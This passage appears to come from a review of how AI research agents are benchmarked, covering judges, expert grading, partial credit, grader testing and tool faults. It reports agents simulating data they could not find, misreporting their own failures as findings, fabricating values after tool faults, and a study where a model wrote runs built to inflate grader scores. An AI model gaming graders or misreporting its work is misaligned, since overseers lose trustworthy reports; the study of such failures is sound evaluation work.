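By contrast, Zhang and colleagues avoid exact matching in SciWorkBench because they consider it poorly suited to research tasks with several defensible solutions. Instead, a language model scores each submission out of 100 against a rubric that experts wrote. The judge is GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, which also had the highest mean score, 57.38, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code at 57.31. The judge isn't told which model produced each submission, but it could still give higher scores to work that resembles its own. With so small a gap, even a very slight bias could have decided first place.

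The published example task concerns ruthenium oxide, a catalyst for splitting water in acid. The agent receives 118 files of measurements and must choose the best of five explanations for why some forms of the catalyst last much longer than others. Choosing the right explanation is worth 5 points out of 100, while auditing the files is worth 20 and reproducing a set of numbers is worth 30. An agent could therefore reach the wrong conclusion and still score more than 90.

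Giving the conclusion so little weight makes sense because a blind guess would be right one time in five, and a model may remember the conclusion from the published article that supplied the data. Guessing and remembering help less when the calculations are also required. But a mean score of 57 then doesn't show how often agents reached the right conclusion. Reporting that share alongside the rubric score would take almost no extra work, because the judge already checks the conclusion.

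A judge that examines the work can also catch failures that a check on the final files would miss. In a task on proteins from human and microbial cells, an agent couldn't find the raw measurements, so it simulated data from lists of protein sequences and analysed that instead. In another task, an agent couldn't install the software for processing electron-microscope images and moved towards a lightweight substitute. Zhang and colleagues warn that files in the expected format can then be mistaken for the finished analysis, even though the agent skipped the standard processing.

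### Grading by the standard for human work

Experts can apply a stricter standard than either a model judge or an answer key. In November 2026, the research institute Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. No model met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but the experts' grades on these tasks averaged about 82% for Fable and 65% for Astra.

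*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which a model's score was the share of requirements for an employee's work that its output met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65%. Epoch counts this as failure because it would have rejected or returned every one of these outputs from an employee.

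One of the mistakes shows the value of expert reading. GPT-6 Astra gave other models too few tokens in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader that compared the reported failure rate with the log would have found nothing wrong, because the runs had failed.

Expert grading is slow, so the sample is small. The October round had 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The choice of tasks also affects the results. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Dropping tasks once a model can do them keeps a benchmark difficult, but it also makes a result of zero passes more likely.

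Experts can compare an agent's work with a professional's instead of giving it a percentage score. The Remote Labor Index does this for freelance projects such as architecture and data analysis. According to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an agent passes only if human evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as what a paid professional delivered for the same project. Claude Fable 5 passed on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index was released. A science benchmark developer could commission an analysis from one specialist and have other specialists compare the agent's work with it. This would allow for different methods, but depends on the commissioned analysis being sound.

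Some open-ended research can have a numerical endpoint. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents try to invent a better way of training a language model. The testers compare the measured improvement with that from a technique in a recent paper that the models had never seen. Agents may use any method, and the best achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. The article's subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", gives a good reason to measure the result instead of grading the agent's account of it. A chemistry benchmark could similarly measure yields, and a biology benchmark could test predictions against data that the agent has not seen.

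A strict endpoint is the better choice when developers can establish the right conclusion in advance, because it is easy to repeat and any outsider can check it. Expert judgment is worth the effort when the quality of the work depends on choices that no answer key can list, such as whether a research plan is worth carrying out. Either way, a laboratory learns more from a separate verdict on whether the work is usable than from an average score.

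### Testing the tasks and the grader

The *Agentic Benchmark Checklist* (2025), a guide for developers of tests of AI agents, distinguishes two kinds of validity. A test has *task validity* when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The three-acid task does poorly on this if a model can answer from memory. A test has *outcome validity* when passing the check means that the agent has solved the task. If the run that mistook acetic acid for propanoic acid passes, the three-acid task has poor outcome validity.

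Published data can cause problems with both. The database of reactions behind some of Crucible's tasks lists palladium, normally a catalyst, as a solvent in thousands of reactions, so an agent that classified it correctly could fail. Liu and colleagues excluded 52,940 reactions whose records gave conflicting conditions. Of the 50 molecular-simulation tasks they took from another benchmark, they kept only the 33 that came with a reference solution that earned full marks in the new environment. The other 17 may be solvable, but the environment could have caused an agent to fail them.

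Zhang and colleagues kept only 98 of 647 candidate tasks for SciWorkBench. Independent experts checked whether each task was realistic, complete and resistant to shortcuts, and trial runs showed whether agents could finish it and the judge could grade it. The low acceptance rate suggests strict selection, but outsiders can't verify the result because the researchers have published one full example but not the other tasks or the grading code.

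scBench-Long reproduced published claims, which is a stronger check than trusting the papers, but people who know the answer they hope to find may make analysis choices that lead to it. A stricter check would be to give the data and the question to an analyst who has not read the paper. This would be most useful for the five tasks that no agent passed, because the cause could be either a very hard task or a wrong answer key.

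Developers can test a grader before they run any agent, by submitting work whose quality they already know. For the acids, they could submit:

1. A correct run, which should pass.
2. A correct run that uses another name for the acid, which should also pass.
3. The run with an extra carbon in chloroacetic acid, which should fail.
4. The run with an extra carbon in acetic acid, which should fail if the benchmark is meant to test the calculation.
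5. An empty file and a fixed guess, which should fail on nearly every task.

A grader that looks only for the words "chloroacetic acid" would misgrade the second and fourth submissions. Crucible's developers run the first kind of test automatically before release, confirming that the reference answer earns full credit. This test can't detect a grader that is too lenient, because a grader that accepts everything would also pass.

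Outside reviews suggest that such problems are common. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch AI had finished reviewing four more benchmarks and graded one as verified and three as flawed. It could not reach a verdict on four others because they had not published enough information. A sample of eight is too small to estimate how many benchmarks are flawed in general.

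## How should partial progress be scored?

An endpoint check gives a score of zero both to a run that failed at the last step and to one that made no progress. This matters little when agents pass about half the tasks, but when almost every run fails, most agents tie near zero and a developer can't tell whether a change to an agent helped.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests 17 models on 46 tasks that they carry out by typing commands, with 90 minutes for each task. The tasks include repairing a climate-analysis program, reproducing a published experiment and playing a long game. At the end of a run, a program checks several subtasks and averages the results into a score from 0 to 1. The subtasks count equally unless the designers gave the final goal more weight.

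| Score | Runs, of 782 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 241 | 30.8% |
| From 0.05 to just under 0.95 | 491 | 62.8% |
| 0.95 or more | 50 | 6.4% |

Only 3.2% of the runs earned the full score of 1. The best model, Grok 4.5, scored at least 0.95 on 28.3% of the tasks and 1 on 19.6%. Ten of the 17 models never scored 1, but this is weak evidence that they are equally good, because an agent with a 4% chance of solving each task would still have a 15% chance of solving none of the 46.

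Partial credit helps distinguish some models that reach 0.95 on the same number of tasks. Neither Kimi K2.6 nor Grok 4.20 reached 0.95 on any task, but Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.25 and Grok 4.20 averaged 0.10. Partial credit is less informative for the four models that reached 0.95 on exactly one task. Their averages range from 0.27 to 0.32, and with one run per task, that gap could be luck.

Newer agents pass enough tasks that success rates can distinguish between the best ones. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 77 tasks and a three-hour limit. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 0.95 on 48.1% of the tasks and 1 on 42.9%. Scientific computing was still among the hardest categories, with an average score of 0.30 across models.

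### An agent that finishes nothing can come out ahead

Suppose agent A solves 50 of 100 tasks and reaches no milestones on the other 50, while agent B reaches 75% of the milestones on every task but solves none.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Average partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% |
| B | 0% | 75% |

B could be an agent that adds a stray carbon to the strongest acid in every trio and therefore always ranks the acids wrongly. It would get nine of its twelve results right each time. A laboratory would get 50 right answers from A and none from B. B would also produce 900 correct intermediate results, but nobody could use them safely without first finding the 300 wrong ones. In practice A would also get partial credit on the tasks it fails, and it would overtake B if it reached more than half of the milestones in those tasks.

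A milder reversal occurred in *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026), a set of 108 office and professional computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). The strongest agents all had partial scores between 41% and 54%, but their completion rates ranged from 8% to about 20%, so partial scores alone make these agents look much more alike than they are.

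The gap between partial credit and full completion is equally wide in scientific work. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to reproduce 93 published results in fields from antenna design to computational chemistry, and graded them on 3,168 weighted criteria. GPT-6 Astra earned 59% of the credit on average, but passed the 90% threshold for a full reproduction on only 13 tasks.

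The scoring criteria cover building the model, running it and validating the paper's claim. Ten agents made 930 attempts, of which 304 earned at least 80% for both building and running, but only 53 of those were full reproductions. On a task about a smartphone antenna, GPT-6 Astra scored 43.5% for working simulations and several correct secondary measurements, although it missed the central result on how well the antenna's ports were matched.

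Other scientific tests have produced similar results. The strongest agent in *SciRigor* (2026) scored 62.6% on a measure that gives partial credit for the chain of evidence, but 18.0% when the whole chain had to hold. The Apodex Team tested twelve models on 97 scientific workflows in *FrontierChallenge* (2026) and concluded that a high partial score does not reliably indicate a complete delivery.

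### What earns credit, and how much

The score depends heavily on what each milestone requires. In the three-acid run with the extra carbon in chloroacetic acid, if the milestones require only a valid geometry and a converged optimisation, only the free energy fails and the run earns 11 of 12 points, or 92%. If they also require the right molecule, the geometry and the optimised structure fail too, and the run earns 75%. Scientific milestones are harder to write than software ones, but they prevent an agent from earning points for converged calculations on the wrong compound.

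The weights matter as much. Here is the same run under four rules, all with the stricter milestones:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Equal weights for the twelve results and the final answer | 9/13 = 69% |
| Half the weight on the answer, the rest shared by the twelve results | 0.5 × 9/12 = 37.5% |
| Credit only for an acid whose four results are all correct | 2/3 = 67% |
| Zero unless the answer is correct | 0% |

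Agent B, which makes this mistake every time, would average 69% under equal weights and beat agent A's 50%. With half the weight on the answer, B would average 37.5% and fall behind A. This weighting also keeps every failed run at or below 50% and every successful run at or above it.

The score doesn't measure how useful a failed run is, whatever the weighting. Suppose another run finishes chloroacetic and formic acid correctly and then hits the time limit. It has eight correct results, so it scores lower than the faulty run under both weightings. But a chemist could complete it with four more calls, whereas the faulty run looks finished and is wrong.

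*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) introduced an early and influential scheme for weighting partial progress. Agents had to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, each with a rubric structured as a tree. The root is the replication of the whole paper, the branches are its main contributions, and the leaves, 8,316 across all the papers, are small requirements that pass or fail. Each branch's score is the weighted average of the items directly below it, so a leaf with a quarter of the weight in a branch that makes up 40% of the total counts for 10% of the total score. One of each paper's original authors helped write its rubric, and the weights reflect importance, not difficulty. The best agent at the time scored 21.0%.

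Each leaf of a PaperBench rubric checks whether the code looks right, whether it ran, or whether the result matches the paper. Matching the results would be enough to define a replication, but Starace and colleagues added the other two kinds of check so that scores could rise gradually. They also released a cheaper version that grades only the code. Its scores correlated only weakly with those on the full benchmark (0.48 for o1), so credit for plausible code is a poor substitute for credit for results.

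*Process-Reward Tactic Evolution for Long-Horizon Bioinformatics Workflows* (2026) gives 60% of the weight to completing the workflow and 40% to biological correctness. An agent that completes every step but gets all the biology wrong would score 0.6, while one that does half of each would score 0.5. This weighting may suit a developer who is teaching agents to operate the software, but a biologist would probably want the weights reversed.

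*Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking work, uses a stricter rule that would also suit science. An agent that fails a mandatory requirement scores zero, no matter how much else it gets right. For the acids, using the right molecule could be mandatory.

Since any set of weights is partly arbitrary, designers should check whether their conclusions change under other weights. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which covers multi-stage data analysis, recomputed its ranking under 11 other ways of combining the same components. The same three agents ranked highest each time, with the same one in first place, and no agent moved more than two places. This check requires no new runs, and readers can repeat it if the benchmark publishes the component scores.

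Even when the ranking of agents is stable, the level of their scores is arbitrary. In thirty of the tasks in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, an agent must work out from examples how a scientific or engineering program behaves, and rebuild it. Scores on these tasks averaged 0.221 under pass-or-fail grading and 0.653 on a six-stage ladder. Li and colleagues take the gap as evidence that pass-or-fail grading discards substantial progress. Pass-or-fail grading does discard some progress, but the size of the gap also depends on how much credit the ladder gives for early stages. A score of 0.653 does not mean that agents did two-thirds of the work.

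### Any valid route

An agent may calculate the acids one at a time or build all three geometries first. A grader that expects milestones in a fixed order and stops at the first failure would score these routes differently. An agent that miscopies the string for chloroacetic acid would get 1 point out of 12 if it starts with that acid, but 9 if it does that acid last.

OSWorld 2.0 avoids this by checking the final state of the computer against all the checkpoints, an average of 27.25 per task, in any order. Its developers also ran one type of audit to find ways to earn points without doing the work, and another to find acceptable work that the grader marked down. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the grader checks only the stops, a driving route would pass. A grader might also mark down a correct document for harmless differences in formatting.

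Scoring milestones in a fixed order makes sense when each step depends on earlier ones. *KISS* (2026) describes a river-flow simulation with 14 milestones, from outlining the river basin to comparing the simulated flow with measurements. An agent can't route water through a basin it hasn't defined, so the last milestone it passed shows how far it got. A run counts as a success only if it passes all 14 and yields a valid measure of fit. Any other run that passes at least one milestone counts as partial.

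### Work that the agent later undoes

An agent can reach a milestone and then undo it, for instance by overwriting a correct structure file. A grader that follows the whole run could give credit for the best state the agent reached, or only for the final state.

Yang, Xie and Xiong (2026), in *PartHackBench*, measured how much the first policy can inflate a score. Comparing an honest run with a manipulated one is usually inconclusive because the manipulated run may have made more real progress, so they built pairs of runs with equal progress. Each of their 18 test tasks sets three to five conditions that a small simulated database should meet. For each task, they took an honest, unfinished run and asked a language model to write a manipulated version that would score higher. A separate program accepted the pair only if the same conditions held at the end of both runs and the agent had brought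 about the same ones in each. They obtained a valid pair for 15 tasks.

In a simple case, both runs end with two of three conditions met, but the manipulated run briefly met all three before undoing one. Scoring each run by its best past state gives the manipulated run 100% and the other run 67%. Over the 15 pairs, this rule scored the manipulated runs 0.252 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.154 to 0.351).

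Yang and colleagues also took 14 honest runs and, in each, reversed something the agent had achieved. Every reversal went undetected because the rule gives credit for past states and never takes it away. The pairs add information about how large the inflation can be and how easily a model can produce it.

| Scoring rule | Average inflation | Reversals detected, of 14 | Average error on honest runs |
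|---|---|---|---|
| Best past state | 0.252 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditions that hold at the end | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Complete success or nothing | 0 | Not reported | 0.540 |
| Model judge, given the list of goals | 0.022 | 10 | 0.036 |
| Model judge, using its own checklist | 0.017 | 12 | 0.041 |

Scoring only the conditions that hold at the end fully resists the attack, because both runs in a pair end with the same conditions met. But it ignores the run's history, so an agent that finished a task and then broke part of it with a careless last edit gets the same score as one that never got beyond that point. Pass-or-fail scoring is just as hard to inflate, but it gives zero to every honest run here, even though these runs met between a quarter and three-quarters of their conditions.

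The model judges were harder to fool than the rule for past states, but their average score inflation rose to 0.069 and 0.048 when the attacker targeted them directly. Because the database is tiny and the attacks were deliberate, the experiment does not show how often ordinary agents gain credit this way.

Agents sometimes lose progress by accident. The grader in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 scored each run every 30 minutes, and 65 runs ended more than 0.05 below their score at 30 or 60 minutes. Most of these runs were on games or puzzles, where a bad move can ruin a good position. Many more runs improved, with 267 of 693 gaining more than 0.05 after the first half hour.

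For computational science, Wu and colleagues use a stricter version of end-state scoring. They delete the agent's outputs, rerun its submitted workflow in a clean environment, and give no credit for a result that doesn't reappear, even if it was correct.

### Programs and models as judges

OSWorld 2.0 scores tasks with programs wherever possible. A model judges only 11.53% of the total score, and never more than half of the score for any task. It answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether an edited image meets the stated requirements. The developers tested each judging prompt on correct work and on similar-looking wrong work before accepting the prompt.

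PaperBench relied much more on a model because an expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt. Its judge cost about $66 per attempt and had an F1 score of 0.83 against human grades, where 1 is perfect and random marking gets 0.49. Some of the judge's errors would cancel out over hundreds of leaves, but a consistent bias towards plausible code would still skew the total score.

The choice of judge can affect partial credit more than the rate of full passes. On the longer conversations in Bank-World, Claude Opus had the highest average score when a GPT model, Sol, was the judge. When Opus was the judge, Gemini scored 0.005 higher than Opus. Opus had the highest rate of full passes under both judges. All these differences were within statistical uncertainty, which is a good reason not to name a leader on partial credit alone.

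### Checklists written by a model

Writing milestones by hand is slow, and many existing benchmarks have none. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) uses a model to write them. People set general rules for a good checklist item once. The model then writes 4 to 15 items for each task from its instructions and official check, and each item includes an exact quotation from the instructions. The model has no access to agents' runs, and the list stays fixed once written, so nobody can adjust it to favour a result.

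A different model then acts as judge, reading the record of each run and marking every item as met, not met or undecidable. Only tool results and file contents count as evidence, so an agent can't raise its score by claiming success. The score is the number of items met divided by the number decided. A run with three items met and nine undecidable would score 100%, so Qin and colleagues also report the share of items the judge could decide.

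The official result is the tenth and last item. A run that fails the official check can therefore score at most 9/10, even if it meets the other nine items.

On the same runs, a passing run outscored a failing one 69% of the time with the checklist and 62% with a single overall grade from the judge. The 95% interval for the difference just includes zero. Checklist scores also matched human judgments more often (73% against 61%) on which of two runs had got further.

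Qin and colleagues then compared pairs of runs, one with written guidance for the agent and one without. In the 879 pairs where both runs failed, the checklist score was more than 0.10 higher with guidance in 20.9% of pairs and more than 0.10 lower in 18.7%. They attribute these differences to the guidance and note that pass-or-fail scoring hides them. But two runs of the same agent also differ by chance, which would produce about as many rises as falls, as happened here. Repeated runs without guidance would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

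The method works only if the record contains the evidence. On 100 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, the judge could not decide 42% of the items, and in 58 of 74 pairs it gave a successful run and a failed run the same score. A scientific analysis script that prints only its final answer would cause the same problem.

### Progress kept and recovered

A separate measure can capture the history that end-state scoring leaves out. In *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), seven models worked on 36 tasks in AI research and engineering, such as making a program faster. The agents saved a version of their work after every round of changes, and a program scored each one. *Retention* compares the final score with the highest score during the run. *Recovery* measures how much of any lost score the agent regains and how many rounds it needs.

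Suppose an agent's score reaches 0.80, drops to 0.50 after a bad change and ends at 0.74. The agent has kept 93% of its peak score (0.74/0.80). It has regained 80% of the score it lost (0.24/0.30), before any deduction for slowness.

These measures can distinguish agents with similar final results. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had average final scores of 0.663 and 0.652. GPT-5.5 was better at producing versions that worked (0.958 against 0.889), while Gemini was better on the combined measure of retention and recovery (0.920 against 0.858). GPT-5.5 would probably gain more from returning to its best saved version, and Gemini from testing its code more carefully.

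A model can have high retention because it had few chances to lose progress. The model that kept the largest share of its peak score, 98.8%, also made the fewest scored rounds, about 2.5 per run, and it recovered less after setbacks than any other model. Reports of retention should therefore include the number of scored rounds and the peak score. Measuring retention also requires a score for every version, which is practical when an agent is improving a reaction yield but not when only the final conclusion can be graded.

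### When partial credit can replace success

If someone needs the finished result, partial credit should supplement the success rate, not replace it. An agent that completes 11 of the 12 steps in a binding-energy calculation still hasn't produced the binding energy. In their survey of molecular agents, Li and colleagues recommend reporting both partial credit and the success rate, with separate results for tasks of different length or difficulty. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web research, adds two intermediate scores, the share of checkpoints that are completely correct and the average share of each checkpoint that is correct. Together, these show whether an agent finishes some parts or leaves all of them partly done.

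Partial credit can be the only score when the parts are useful separately and the user can tell which ones are right. If an agent calculates free energies for 300 acids to fill a database, and an independent check catches the bad values, 280 good entries are worth nearly as much as 300. The share of correct entries is then a better measure of success than whether all 300 are correct. Partial credit is also enough for an optimisation task, where a higher yield is better even if it falls short of the maximum.

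A partial score can also temporarily replace success during development, when every version of an agent fails every task. The developer should first check, on easier tasks that some runs pass, that higher partial scores go with more successes. On scBench-Long, rubric scores were only a rough guide to which runs reached the right conclusion. Alternatively, the developer can use prepared starts to compare versions by their success rates on the last few stages, which an agent may complete even if it can't complete the whole task. Training an agent to maximise partial credit is riskier. Qin and colleagues warn that an agent could learn to produce records that satisfy each checklist item without doing the work behind it.

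## How can agents be tested fairly when tools fail or give noisy results?

An agent can pass or fail a run for reasons unrelated to its decisions. A database may be offline when the agent needs it, or a simulation may start from an unlucky random number. If only one of two equally good agents hits the outage, the other will look better. But the test should include some kinds of chance, because handling them is part of scientific work. A chemist who measures a yield of 62% has to judge whether a second measurement might give 55%, and so does an agent doing the same work.

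Tools introduce chance in four main ways:

| Source | Example | What a tester should do |
|---|---|---|
| Outages and timeouts | The structure database doesn't answer | Remove them, or cause them on purpose in separate runs |
| Changing data and software | A database adds records between two runs | Freeze the versions |
| Random numbers in programs | A simulation gives −9.1 kcal/mol once and −8.7 the next time | Control them during the run and allow for them in grading |
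| Measurement noise | Two readings of the same sample differ | Keep it |

Outages mostly reflect the state of a server on a particular day. A laboratory that will use the agent with that server needs to know how the agent handles them, but a tester can learn this more reliably by causing outages than by waiting for them.

The right answer to a task can change when the underlying data is updated. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) describes a program that picks out emerging topics from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Its developers saved a copy of the database in August 2026 and later ran the same program with the updates issued up to October. It picked the same twenty topics, but eight of them changed position in the ranking. A grader that used the August ranking as its answer key would reject a correct ranking of the October records.

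Computing resources also affect scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, differed by six percentage points between the set-ups with the most and least computing resources. The top models on such a test are often only a few points apart. Terminal-Bench (2026) later changed 28 tasks, and pass rates rose most where outdated components, unsuitable resources or faulty task descriptions had caused the failures. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose resource limits that did not affect the scores.

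Measurement noise is different because dealing with it is part of research. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* that instruments drift and reagents vary between batches. They add that a failed experiment can be informative, since the agent has to decide whether to repeat it, change the protocol or avoid those conditions. The agents in Arai's diamond laboratory discovered a drifting signal only because they repeated their reference measurements, which they would have had no reason to do in a test with perfect instruments.

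### Fixing random numbers

Programs generate random numbers from a starting value called a *seed*, and the same seed gives the same sequence. A tester can make most calculations repeatable by fixing the seeds, program versions and data.

If every call uses the same seed, an agent that runs a simulation five times to estimate its uncertainty will get five identical answers and might conclude that the result is exact. A better method is to derive the seed from the request and the number of times the agent has made it. Two agents that run the same simulation for the third time then get the same answer, but each agent's first, second and third answers differ. The tester should also use a different set of seeds each time a task is repeated, because one set may happen to favour a particular conclusion.

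### Replaying recorded answers

When a tool depends on an outside service, the tester can record the service's answers in advance and replay them during the test. The simplest version replays them in the order they were recorded. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) explains that this breaks with agents because they may make the same harmless requests in a different order. If the recording starts with chloroacetic acid and the agent looks up formic acid first, it gets the string for the wrong molecule. The replay should therefore match each request to a recorded answer by tool and arguments. If calls can change something, such as using up a sample, the replay must also track the current state.

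Sooner or later an agent will ask for something that nobody recorded. Suppose the recording covers the three acids, and the agent adds the stray carbon to chloroacetic acid. The tester could handle the unrecorded molecule in several ways:

- Returning an error would warn the agent about a mistake that real chemistry software would accept.
- Returning the closest recorded answer would give it the result for chloroacetic acid and so repair the mistake.
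- Asking a language model to invent a plausible answer would give it a number without a calculation behind it.
- Running the real program would give it the correct result for the wrong molecule, as in a laboratory.

*GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of travel planning, combines the second and third methods. The software finds the eight most similar recorded requests, and a language model writes an answer in the same style. The software stores these invented answers in a log separate from the main recording, so researchers can later replace them with real ones. This works well when requests differ only in how the agent writes a city's name, but it is riskier in chemistry, where one extra letter can mean a different compound.

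For calculations, the safest choice is to use recorded results only to save time and to run the program whenever a recording is missing. Physical experiments usually have no such fallback, so the tester should say that the result is unavailable, not count the request against the agent's budget, and report how often this happened. If it happens often, the test is measuring how closely agents follow the recorded route. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* also recommends confirming any improvement seen in a simulator on the live system, because a simulator and its grader can miss the same problems.

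### Setting tolerances from repeated runs

Randomness also affects grading, since an agent can do everything correctly and still get a slightly different number. *ReproBridge* (2026), which covers the reproduction of machine-learning results, describes a measured result as

Y = μ + D + ε

Here μ is the average result of a faithful experiment, D is the shift caused by departures from the specified method, and ε is random variation. A grader should allow for ε but detect D. The published value is only one observation, and perhaps a lucky one, so it can't serve as μ. For each task, the developers therefore collected five human-verified results and used their spread to set the tolerance.

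*CORE-Bench* (2024), an earlier test of reproducing published research, used three manual runs per task. Both use a *prediction interval*, the range that should contain a new result from the same method 95% of the time. If n reference runs have a standard deviation of s, and the results follow a normal distribution, the interval is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where t comes from a standard statistical table and is larger when there are fewer runs. Suppose the reference runs of a binding simulation have a standard deviation of 0.3 kcal/mol:

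| Reference runs | Tolerance in standard deviations | Tolerance in kcal/mol |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

Reference runs take a lot of resources, but using too few makes faulty results more likely to pass. For example, an agent that omits the salt and shifts the result by 1 kcal/mol would usually pass with three reference runs and usually fail with ten.

When a task has many uncertain results, a faithful run can easily fail by chance. If ten results each have a 95% chance of being within tolerance and vary independently, a faithful run gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. *CORE-Bench* required every answer to be within its interval, but this mattered little because only 17 of its 181 questions had answers that varied between runs. If a benchmark has more such questions, its developer should widen the intervals so that a faithful run passes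 the whole task about 95% of the time.

Some results can be checked with a single run. The instructions for reproducing a paper in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which revisits CORE-Bench, first require comparing the new value with the published one, allowing only for rounding. They require two more runs and a prediction interval only if the values disagree.

### Why faults per call distort comparisons of length

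*Fault injection* means making a tool fail or return a wrong result on purpose. The simplest design gives every call the same chance of failing, but then longer tasks contain more faults. If each call fails with a probability of 10%, the chance of at least one fault in n calls is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. In the table below, the agent makes no mistakes of its own and recovers from 90% of faults, whatever the length of the task:

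| Calls | Chance of at least one fault | Average number of faults | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 0.4 | 96% |
| 12 | 72% | 1.2 | 89% |
| 20 | 88% | 2 | 82% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 5 | 61% |

A reader might conclude that the agent handles faults worse on long tasks, even though its skill is the same at every task length. The design also penalises careful agents, because each extra check is another call that can fail.

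*AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) used this design. Agents fill in the blanks in a timetable or similar plan, using tools that read from fixed files. In one experiment, the software randomly rejected calls with a probability of 0%, 10% or 30%. Performance fell even at 10%, and failures were especially harmful on tasks with more blanks or more misleading options. The model tested averaged 156 steps per task in the main experiment. If every step were a call, a run of that length would have about 16 failures at the 10% rate. The results show that frequent failures reduce performance, but not that the agent handles each failure worse on longer tasks. The experiment also covered only one model and one of the benchmark's six subject areas.

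*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) also set fault rates per call, for short tasks such as booking a meeting or a flight. At the medium setting, 17.5% of calls failed. Fault-free runs took about two calls for scheduling tasks and more than five for travel tasks, so roughly a third of scheduling runs and two-thirds of travel runs would have included a failed call. Agents passed 98.75% of runs with timeouts only, 97.5% with partial responses and 93.75% when services refused them for making too many requests. Gupta concludes that these refusals do the most harm, but each condition had only 80 runs, so the gap between the best and worst was four runs.

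The same study compared two harness designs. Agents that alternated reasoning and tool calls recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and agents that also reflected on their failures recovered from 35 of 52. Reporting recovery per fault is a good way to reduce the effect of task length, but these samples are too small to show that reflection made recovery worse.

A *matched fault schedule* avoids much of the problem by giving every agent the same faults. Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, compared recovery methods on 100 tasks with the same faults, tools and success criteria. When each method had only one recovery attempt, choosing a remedy to suit the failure gave 94.0% success, compared with 85.3% for retrying and 88.2% for making a new plan. Neither the faults nor the number of attempts explains the difference,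 since both were the same for every method.

Giving agents the same fault is harder when they choose their own steps. If the fifth call always fails, one agent could lose a geometry calculation and another a simple lookup. It is better to attach the fault to an operation, such as the first free-energy calculation for formic acid, and place it inside the chemistry program so that it also affects an agent that runs everything from one script. To study the effect of task length, the tester can inject one fault into each task, whether short or long.

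### Faults with and without an error message

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured separately whether agents notice a fault and whether they recover from it. Six models attempted 24 tasks with tools for jobs such as travel booking and file management. In most of the 1,920 trials, the software was set to cause one fault partway through. It could make a call time out, remove a tool, reject an argument or return a wrong value in the right format, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60%. Later calls worked normally unless they needed the removed tool.

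Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message, but in only 58.8% of those with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault, partly because the tools sometimes produced real errors. Some of the problems they reported in the wrong-value trials were therefore probably unrelated to the injected fault. Asking agents to check every result did not help.

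Recovery was harder to measure. Kraishan compared the final state of each faulted run with that of a fault-free run by the same model, but even two fault-free runs agreed only 63.3% of the time. Without this baseline, a tester would have blamed the faults for many differences that also occur between fault-free runs. Removing a tool was the only fault that clearly lowered agreement, to 39.9%.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied what agents report after a tool fault. They gave agents 30 tasks with known answers, using real files and databases, and introduced nine types of fault at specified tool calls. Every task had another way to reach the answer. Across four models and 2,100 runs, 19% to 68% of each model's answers were correct and 6% to 26% were *fabrications*, which the researchers define as wrong or unsupported values presented as fact. The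 rest were honest failures, in which the agent gave no result or said that it couldn't get one.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data without an error | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Locked database | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

In one run, the tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue. The correct total was $48,750. "Fabricated" is a harsh word for this, because the agent added up the numbers it received and mistakenly accepted them as complete. The figure for partial data may be too low, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault fired, the tool's output contained nothing the fault could change, and Kaynar and colleagues kept those runs in the results.

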